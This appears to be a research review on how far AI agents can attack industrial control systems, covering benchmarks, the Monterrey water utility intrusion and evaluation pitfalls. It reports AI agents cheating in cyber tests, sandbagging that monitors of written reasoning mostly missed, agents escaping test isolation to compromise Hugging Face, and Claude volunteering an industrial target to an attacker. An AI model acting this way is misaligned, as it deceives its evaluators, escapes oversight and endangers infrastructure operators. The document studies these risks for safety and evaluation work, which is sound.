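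| Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial system | Before the industrial part of the network | Completing all seven steps |
| CritBench | Emulated substation devices | Connected to a device, or given its files | Giving a correct answer or changing the device's state |
| Frenos | Simulation | Given a description of the target | Producing a plan that worked in simulation |

Cooling Tower and PLCBench could be ranked in the opposite order. Cooling Tower covers more of the attack chain, but PLCBench uses real controllers and measures the process separately, which matters more for judging physical effects.

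PLCBench is the best support for the claim that an agent can get from a network connection to a sustained physical effect without an expert's help. It has named models, 240 attempts, fixed scoring rules and a check that each goal was possible. Booz Allen's tests are weaker evidence for that claim, but they used the most lifelike equipment, and they make it more believable that an agent could also reach the controller and that real machinery would respond.

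Multiplying results from different tests would not reliably estimate how often an agent could complete a whole attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every run, and GPT 5.5 sustained physical effects in 79% of its PLCBench episodes, but these are different models attacking unrelated targets. Astra is the newer model and might do better than GPT 5.5 on PLCBench. A real control network might also separate its controllers from the office computers far better than in either test.

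PLCBench had no operators to respond to attacks. In 40 of its episodes, an agent kept the process in an abnormal state for at least five seconds but never achieved the full goal. At a staffed plant, an alarm during that time might have prompted an operator to take manual control, which might also have stopped some of the 75 attempts that succeeded. Zhou and colleagues suggest that defenders could step in at this stage, but they did not measure how much time an operator would have to react.

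## What documented intrusions show

Real attacks involve working plants, staff who can respond and people who mean harm, all of which the tests on controllers lacked. But real attacks have no control group. Investigators can sometimes learn how an attacker used an AI model, but not what the same attacker would have done without it.

### How investigators infer AI's contribution

The most informative evidence is a log of the attacker's sessions with a model. If the model worked as an agent, the log shows which steps the attacker requested, which steps the model proposed and which commands the model ran. Investigators recovered such logs after a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands run by the AI, or about five commands per prompt.

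That ratio shows how much work the attacker delegated, but not how much uplift the attacker got. Either an expert in a hurry or a newcomer who understood little of what was happening could have sent the 1,088 prompts. The wording of the prompts may help tell which, because newcomers need more explained to them, but experts also ask models about things they could have worked out themselves.

Scripts that intruders leave behind don't show how long they took to write or how many versions failed, and without a session log, investigators may have to guess whether a model wrote them. The amount of code is also a poor guide to how quickly the work went. In Anthropic's robot experiment, the team that wrote far more code took longer to get a control program working.

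AI companies' account records are a third kind of evidence. They can reveal attacks that the victims never noticed, but outsiders usually can't check the records. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. According to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed the report because it gave them no technical traces to search for.

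None of this evidence shows how the attackers would have performed without AI, so investigators rely on their experience of other attacks. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an account of the intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, estimates that AI cut days or weeks of tool development to hours. That could mean a threefold speed-up, if three eight-hour days became eight hours, or a sixtyfold one, if three 40-hour weeks became two hours. Dragos also compares the time the attacker took to map the network with "a typical manual operation", which may be faster or slower than this attacker would have been without AI.

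### The Monterrey water utility

The intrusion was part of the campaign against Mexican government agencies, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's conversations with Claude on a server that anyone could access. Gambit later asked Dragos to examine the attack on the utility, which provides water and drainage to the Monterrey area. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

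Published accounts disagree on the number of attackers and government victims. Check Point Research describes a single attacker, while Live Science describes a small group. Gambit counted nine government agencies among the victims, but Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts eleven government organisations as well as the utility.

The attacker gave two commercial models different jobs. Claude did most of the technical work. It planned the intrusion, wrote the tools, tested them and fixed them when they failed. Its main program was 17,000 lines long. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the data the attacker collected and wrote structured reports in Spanish, which the attacker used to set new tasks for Claude.

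SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that an attacker got into a water utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to study it. Within hours, Claude found a server that connected office computers with industrial systems. It judged the server strategically important and recommended it as a priority target, although the attacker had not asked it to look for industrial systems. Claude then researched the server product and made two rounds of automated attempts to get in.

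All the attempts failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could see what the utility's equipment was doing. It also found no new industrial technique, because the AI-written tools relied on publicly documented methods. PLCBench starts with a connection to a controller. The attack ended before that point, so it provides no evidence about whether Claude could have affected the pumps.

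Claude's unprompted recommendation is the part of the case that matters most for infrastructure. An experienced intruder might have recognised the server or looked up its name in a minute, but this one apparently wasn't looking for it. Suppose 100 data thieves get into utilities' office networks each year, ten of them notice a route towards the control systems and try it, and 2% of those who try get through. That gives an expected 0.2 successes a year. If agents pointed out the route to all 100 and half of them tried it, the expected number would rise to 1 a year, with the success rate still at 2%.

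*AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing organisation, concludes that AI is expanding the pool of people who can target operational technology. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems, but Cybersecurity Dive, citing Gambit, reports that the attacker broke into several other victims manually. The case therefore supports only the narrower claim that AI may have widened the choice of targets for someone who could already hack office networks, and doesn't show that a newcomer could have done the same.

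Both security companies stood to gain from the story. Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and uses the case to argue that preventive measures alone are no longer enough, although a login screen kept this attacker out. But Dragos also said, against its commercial interest, that AI provided no new industrial capability and that it has not seen autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems.

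### How the AI companies and the victims responded

Anthropic confirmed part of the account, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). A representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The representative also said that the attacker had kept trying until Claude's safeguards failed, and that Claude still refused some requests afterwards. When Dragos published its findings in May, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* said the magazine had asked Anthropic for comment but included no reply.

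In February, OpenAI said that the attacker had tried to misuse its models and that the models had refused. In May, it told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, work it called "inherently dual use". Both statements could be true if the models refused to help with hacking but agreed to summarise files. However, Gambit says that ChatGPT also advised the attacker on moving through networks, which is hard to reconcile with the February statement. OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

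The victims have confirmed little. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breaches, the state of Jalisco denied that attackers had breached it, and the Monterrey utility did not immediately comment. The public account of what happened inside the utility therefore depends mostly on the attacker's records and two companies' reading of them.

### The August 2026 advisory

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced a warning about attackers who were using AI to write scripts for attacking industrial controllers (NSA, 2026). The NSA wrote the full advisory with the US cybersecurity (CISA), law enforcement (FBI), energy (DOE) and environmental (EPA) agencies. Some of its statements describe what the attackers were doing, while others are judgements about their intentions or possible harm.

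| Kind of statement | What the agencies reported |
|---|---|
| Observed | Attackers looked for poorly protected controllers from one manufacturer, used AI to write and revise attack scripts, and read and wrote data on controllers |
| Judged likely | The attackers were studying targets and developing their abilities in preparation for disrupting infrastructure |
| Possible | Stopped processes, damaged equipment and accidents involving staff |

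The agencies named no attacker and reported no disruption. As in PLCBench, a controller can accept a change without the attacker achieving the intended physical effect. The agencies were unsure why the attackers had written data to the controllers, and listed reconnaissance, testing and preparation for later disruption as possible reasons.

According to the advisory, AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. The agencies gave no measurements to support this. Their technical account also doesn't explain how they knew AI had written the scripts, or what the attackers could do before they used AI. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish. The agreement of five agencies makes the use of AI credible, but it doesn't show how much AI helped.

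The scripts also relied on existing public software to communicate with the controllers. Attackers could have used that software without AI, so it belongs in the baseline. Similar tools made a large difference in CritBench. If the public software handled much of the difficult work here too, AI may have contributed fairly little.

### The 2026 attacks on US water systems

A few weeks before the advisory, attackers physically disrupted US water systems, and no agency publicly attributed the disruption to AI. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found one Monday that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The town used water stored in a tank while staff took manual control, and they restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

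Other places were hit at about the same time. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents in at least seven states from 27 July, with effects including flooding and loss of water pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) reported that some communities had to boil their water and some utilities had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period.

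Later counts were higher, but they measured different things. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* relies on unnamed sources for its count of states. University of Minnesota's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports disrupted controls in more than 30 communities in Minnesota alone. In late August, CISA said that attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water-sector systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Some of those systems may not have been disrupted, so the CISA figure can't be used as a count of successful attacks.

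US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). As of 12 August, the US government had not officially blamed anyone. It had blamed Iranian-affiliated attackers for earlier disruption at water systems, in an advisory that EPA (2026) announced in April.

The July attacks needed little engineering knowledge. The attackers locked operators out of controllers, and the effects depended on what each controller did and whether staff could work without it. The FBI and EPA suggest that contractors' use of similar set-ups for several customers may have helped the attackers repeat their success. An attack can therefore spread widely without an agent to adapt it to each new site.

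If the attackers didn't use AI, crude disruption of small water systems is already a real possibility without it. An agent that helped a newcomer do the same would then add attackers, but it wouldn't make a new kind of attack possible. The original attackers might gain little from such an agent. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, notes that suspected Iranian hackers have long studied American infrastructure and its controllers.

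However, the attackers may have used AI without anyone finding out. Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor CISA's bulletin mentions AI or includes a request for evidence of it from victims. According to a news report reposted by Fixed Intel, OpenAI said in October 2024 that an Iranian group known for earlier attacks on water systems had used ChatGPT to plan attacks on industrial systems. Nobody has publicly shown that this group carried out the July attacks, but its history is a reason not to treat the agencies' silence as evidence that the attackers worked without AI.

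The August advisory on AI-written scripts concerned one manufacturer's controllers. When the FBI issued its notice, it had seen the July attacks only on controllers from a different manufacturer. Some press coverage still links the attacks to the scripts. Sabin describes the scripts' target as a device that played a key role in the attacks on water systems, which is true only of industrial controllers in general.

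| Case | Public evidence of AI use | Furthest result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | Session logs and scripts | Failed attempt to enter a system close to OT |
| August advisory | Agencies' statement | Data read from and written to controllers |
| July water attacks | None | Flooding, loss of pressure and notices to boil water |

The case with the best evidence of AI use had no physical effect, and there is no public evidence that AI was used in the attacks with the clearest physical effects. Three cases are far too few to suggest that AI makes attackers less effective, and the pattern may just reflect which attackers left their logs publicly accessible.

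### Which attacks come to light

Attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring exposed every AI-assisted operation in Check Point Research's review. Victims' defences exposed none of them, because commands run by an AI look much like those run by a skilled person. Attackers who protect their records and run an open-weight model on their own computers are therefore probably missing from the published cases. They may also be among the most capable, so these cases could understate what AI-assisted attackers can do.

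Failed attacks are missing from public cases. A newcomer who spends a weekend with an agent and never gets into a network may leave nothing that anyone would investigate. These cases therefore can't show what share of AI-assisted attempts succeed, and they probably make success look more common than it is.

Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and attacks that involve AI attract more attention than those that don't. Suppose 200 attackers use AI and 200 don't, and 10% of each group succeed. Companies publish half of the 20 AI-assisted successes, a tenth of the 20 unaided ones, and one in 60 of the failures in each group. The public record would then show ten successes and three failures with AI, and two successes and three failures without it. The apparent success rate would be 77% with AI and 40% without it, even though AI made no difference to the actual rate.

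The same few companies also supply much of the evidence. Fortune (2026) mentions a Reuters report that Russian-speaking criminals used an AI coding assistant to hack a Belgian chemical company and six other firms. That report, like the Monterrey case, relies on data from Gambit. Kaspersky's incident review covers only what researchers chose to publish, which is a related problem.

Minnesota law makes individual reports of cyberattacks nonpublic, so the state has not named most of the affected water systems, according to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide*. Only four cities had disclosed the effects on their own. Confidentiality may make utilities more willing to report attacks, but it also prevents outside researchers from comparing the towns that lost water with those that didn't.

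### What better incident records would contain

Existing records leave out most of the information needed to judge uplift. CISA asks for an incident's date and place, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment used and a contact. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, names the models used in Monterrey and summarises the harm. The AI-generated summary describes an "attempted OT system breach" but doesn't mention how skilled the attacker was or how much time AI saved.

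A more useful record would divide the attack into stages and show, for each step, whether a person or a model proposed it, which of them carried it out, how long it took and how it ended. It would also list the model's version, its tools, its refusals and any corrections by the attacker. Investigators in the Monterrey case could probably fill in much of this from the session logs. For the July water attacks they might have to leave most of it blank, and the record should show whether anyone looked for AI use before reporting none.

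To estimate how much time an agent saved an attacker, investigators need a comparison as well as a log. Suppose a log shows that an attacker and an agent mapped a utility's network in six hours. Investigators could build a replica of the network and ask specialists to map it without AI. If the specialists took 12 to 30 hours, the agent would have made someone with their skill two to five times faster. If newcomers couldn't map it without AI in a month, the agent might have made the attack possible for a newcomer. Investigators would need to know the attacker's prior skill to tell which comparison applies.

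Earlier attacks by the same person are probably the best evidence of that skill. In the Mexican campaign, the attacker reportedly broke into some victims' systems manually and others with AI, which gives researchers an unusual opportunity to compare how long each break-in took and how far it got. The comparison would be imperfect, since the attacker chose when to use AI and may have saved it for the hardest targets or the dullest work.

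To reduce selection effects, agencies could investigate a random sample of reported intrusions, including failed ones, and search each equally thoroughly for AI use. AI companies could help by checking whether the times of an attacker's commands match activity on accounts on their services. This check would miss models that attackers run themselves, so the measured share of AI-assisted attacks would be a minimum. Agencies could publish totals for each attack stage and outcome without naming the towns involved.

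## How far test results can be trusted

Incident records rarely show what an attacker could have done without AI, so judgements about agents rest mostly on tests. Test conditions can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it would be against a working plant.

### Conditions that exaggerate the danger

The lack of defenders is the easiest of these conditions to measure. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI agents as defenders to simulated networks that other AI agents were attacking. The attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. Tests without defenders exaggerate the danger less for targets that nobody monitors, which may include some small water utilities.

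Planted flaws also exaggerate the danger, and switching off a model's safeguards can do the same. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the tendency of the company's models to compromise infrastructure during one cyber test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that testing a model only with its safeguards on makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. A release decision needs results from tests with the safeguards on and with them off.

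### Conditions that hide the danger

Tests can greatly understate an agent's ability if they limit it to too few tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the limit on each cyber task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and the newest models' time horizon at 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger limit. Extra computing helped most where agents could check their own work, so it might help less at a pumping station with slow or faulty sensors.

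Poor tools can hide ability too, as they did in CritBench, and so can the lack of skilled helpers like Forescout's researchers.

Refusals are a problem for outside testers who can't switch off safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A score published for Fable 5 could therefore partly reflect the performance of Opus 4.8.

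These errors often occur in the same test, and they don't reliably cancel out. On The Last Ones, for example, agents faced no defenders but had a limited token budget. Results are most informative when an agent succeeds under difficult conditions or fails under generous ones. An agent that has good tools and a large budget but can't take over an undefended network probably can't take over a defended one.

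### Elicitation and failed tests

*Elicitation* means trying to draw out a model's full ability, for instance with better instructions, better tools, more computing power or repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's capability doesn't describe the elicitation, it is only a claim about one test configuration.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a run of failures should change an evaluator's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if it isn't. After n independent failures, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by:

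[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that an agent can overfill a tank on a test rig, and that an agent without this ability would never succeed, so q₀ is zero. The table shows how the evaluators should revise that 50% estimate after the agent fails.

| Chance that a capable agent succeeds in one attempt (q₁) | After one failure | After ten failures |
|---|---|---|
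| 90% | 9% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 44% | 10% |
| 5% | 49% | 37% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Good elicitation raises q₁. If the token limit is too low for any agent to finish the task, q₁ is zero, and even a thousand failures give no evidence about the tested agent's ability.

Evaluators can check their elicitation by testing a *positive control*, a model already known to have the ability, under the same conditions. If the control also fails, the test is probably at fault. PLCBench's script was not a full positive control, because it couldn't show whether 100 actions were enough for a capable agent that had to discover the set-up for itself.

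### Models that recognise a test

The formula assumes independent attempts. An agent that fails on purpose could fail every attempt for the same reason, so ten failures might be only slightly stronger evidence of inability than one. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines *sandbagging* as deliberately suppressing ability on an evaluation. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour can establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. This theoretical argument doesn't show how often current models hold back.

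*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that test results lose their validity if models behave differently in tests and in ordinary use. The effect might be large. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. However, the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, so suspicion may not have caused the caution. In one episode, a model suspected that the test's correct answer might be to refuse, but followed the instruction anyway.

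Evaluators can't rule out with a single measurement that a model is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of studying this awareness in open models and found that the measures barely correlated. A model that never mentions a test in its reasoning may still respond to signs of one.

Awareness of being tested can also make an agent look more dangerous. An agent may be more willing to attack a plant it believes is simulated than one it knows people depend on. The test would then fairly measure the agent's skill but exaggerate its willingness to help a saboteur.

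### Cheating and reported scores

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often five models tried to break the rules of its cyber tests. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model took it to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

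| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum rates, because AISI searched the records with a language model that may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI attributes partly to differences in training.

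The rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, so subtracting them from published scores can give the wrong result. If a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and tries to cheat in 14, the number of legitimate successes could be anywhere from 46, if all 14 attempts led to successes, to 60, if none did. Even 46 could understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those 14 tasks within the rules.

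Only someone who examines the runs can tell which figure is right. AISI says it manually reviews the records behind its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them. Asking the models is less reliable, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete, with Opus 4.7 producing none for 87% of its cheating actions.

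### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, agents in cyber tests broke into outside organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases among 141,006 runs. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments supplied by Irregular had left a connection open. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case with its own models in Irregular's tests.

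AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed that the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first review had missed, and revised that explanation. It now thinks Claude tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and was reckless in pursuing its task. When researchers reran parts of the most worrying incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. A model's stated beliefs are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat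 a real target.

The incidents also provide some evidence about capability. Nobody had planted flaws in Hugging Face's systems for the agents to find, although the attack involved many agents and a lot of computing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI announced its involvement, but the two organisations that Anthropic initially reached about its incidents hadn't noticed anything. Their failure to notice makes undefended test ranges look somewhat more realistic.

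Contact between agents can also distort success rates. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries across runs that were supposed to be separate, and some agents in AISI's tests used material that an earlier agent had left behind. If one agent finds a solution and nine others copy it, the ten successes are evidence of only one discovery.

Tasks that seemed impossible contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. AISI had also worded some of its tasks wrongly, so agents believed those tasks had no permitted solution.

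The three organisations have since changed how they test:

- OpenAI has strengthened isolation and now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all evaluations that involve tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- Anthropic has added monitoring, pre-release tests based on the incidents, and requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.
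- AISI now requires a justification for internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and is adding checks that agents can solve each task as intended.

### Implications for physical equipment

Testers can't undo a burst pipe the way they can restore a simulated network from a copy. A rig for testing agents on real equipment should therefore have no connection to a working plant, contain only harmless materials, and use expendable machines. It also needs protections that no software can override, such as a mechanical relief valve and a power switch within a person's reach. OpenAI's 30-minute limit would be far too long for a tank that can overflow in five minutes.

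Safer test designs make the results less informative, as happened with PLCBench's simulated tanks and Booz Allen's human approvals. Testers could start with simulated equipment and use real machines only for questions they can't answer in simulation.

### Who runs the tests

Developers have the fullest access, including to unreleased models and versions without safeguards, but they also have a commercial interest in concluding that a model is safe enough to release. Outside reviewers can catch weak arguments if they see enough of the evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used non-public material and found that the Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

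Commercial evaluators such as Irregular have expertise that developers may lack, but they depend on developers for access and future work. Irregular's part in the incidents shows that outside testers can make serious mistakes. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a shared fund for assessments, which would make evaluators less dependent on any single developer. The money would still come from the industry, so the fund would need rules to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators.

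Unpaid work avoids the financial conflict but doesn't guarantee access. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact material, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted in the report.

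Government institutes don't sell security products, but they may depend on developers to volunteer their models, which would give them a reason to avoid offending those developers. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, while giving access to similar US organisations. A single withheld model doesn't establish a policy, and AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. One critic quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* wants governments to make independent testing mandatory.

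Security vendors often have the best industrial equipment and the most experience of real attacks, but alarming results can help them sell protection. Some also sell the tests. SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its ranges, offers similar ones commercially in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. This is a reason for other teams to repeat important results on ranges that SpecterOps didn't build, though it doesn't make SpecterOps's ranges unreliable.

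### What a report should disclose

Published guidance already covers much of what readers need. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its methods. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds whether the tested version differs from the released one and whether any evaluations went unreported. AISI and Irregular want evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. For a test of whether an agent could help someone attack infrastructure, a report should disclose at least:

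- the threat that the test represents, where the agent started and what counted as success;
- the exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how often the model refused or passed work to another model;
- any planted flaws, defenders and safety systems;
- the agent's tools, human help and budget, and whether its success rate was still rising when the budget ran out;
- the number of attempts, including discarded ones, and the margin of error;
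- how the evaluators looked for cheating, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, and how they scored affected runs;
- how people of a stated skill level performed without the agent, and how a positive control performed if the agent failed;
- who paid for the test, what access the evaluators had, and what the developer could change or remove before publication.

Evaluators can do all this without publishing attack steps or the details of a weakness. If they withhold such details, they can say what kind of information is missing and let a second team check the withheld material under secure conditions.

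## How capability judgements decide releases

After an agent has been tested, its developer usually decides whether people outside the company may use it, under rules the developer wrote itself. Most of those rules rely on a *capability threshold*, a predefined level of ability that triggers stronger protections or limits on release.

### From a threat scenario to a release

Developers start with a scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advises companies to specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and then to identify the stages at which AI would help most. For a water system, the scenario might be a small group that can break into a utility's offices but can't get from there to the pumps. A model would reach the threshold if it could get such a group to the pumps,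 and developers could test this on a simulated utility.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses capability levels to decide which models need safeguards and when. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The same attacker must also have been unable to cause that harm, at that scale or cost, with tools like those of 2021. OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a model at the *High* level, which means that the model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. If a model reaches the *Critical* level by creating a new kind of threat, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development.

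OpenAI staff decide which scores would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold, then run automated tests. They can add deeper work, such as exercises led by experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which weighs all the evidence and isn't bound by the scores. If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it also judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the decision.

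### The burden of proof

Test results often leave evaluators unsure whether an agent is dangerous. The release then depends on whether the company restricts an agent only after tests have shown that it is dangerous, or restricts it until tests have ruled the danger out.

Suppose an agent has tried ten times to overfill a tank on a test rig and failed each time. A capable agent would succeed one time in five, and evaluators now put the chance that this agent is capable at 10%. A company that restricts agents only when it is at least 95% sure they are dangerous would release this one. A company that releases agents only when the chance of danger is below 5% would hold it back, but four more failures would lower the estimate to about 4%, and the company would then release it.

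The right cut-off depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the agent is dangerous, D the harm from releasing a dangerous agent, and W the cost of withholding a harmless one. Withholding is the better choice when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as:

p > W / (W + D)

If the harm from releasing a dangerous agent (D) is 19 times the loss from withholding a safe one (W), the cut-off is 5%, and a company should withhold an agent with a 10% chance of being dangerous. If D and W are equal, the cut-off is 50% and the company should release it. People who agree about the test results can therefore disagree about the release because they disagree about the sizes of D and W. Companies can lower D by adding safeguards and lower W by giving the agent to selected defenders.

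Scoring rules can also shift the burden of proof. In some biology tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts refusals as successes, because a model may refuse a question it could have answered. This raised Astra's score on a set of virology questions from 55.8% to 63.1%. Both figures are well above OpenAI's warning level of 31%, so the rule didn't change the outcome here, but it could in a closer case.

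A finding that a model is above a capability threshold is also more trustworthy than a finding that it is below one, because an agent that fails may be hiding its ability. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose and conceal it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors on one test and none on another. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this.

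### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and turn them into working exploits, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

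On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, was at this level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies.

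According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models used. OpenAI took these precautions partly in response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so they don't show what it would have done in response to the warning about Astra alone.

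On 1 September, OpenAI said further tests had convinced it that Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into exploits, but some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it had memorised. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

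OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas or technical advice. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

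These results are strong evidence of skill, but they cover one browser and one operating system, which are not "many" critical systems. Irregular's tests also found unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases, although Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence for the second condition was weaker at the time. AISI's more relevant Zero Energy result came three months later.

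OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. It had trained the model to resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers that can pause an answer while another model checks it, and a separate system that monitors the agent for unauthorised actions. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version of the model, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

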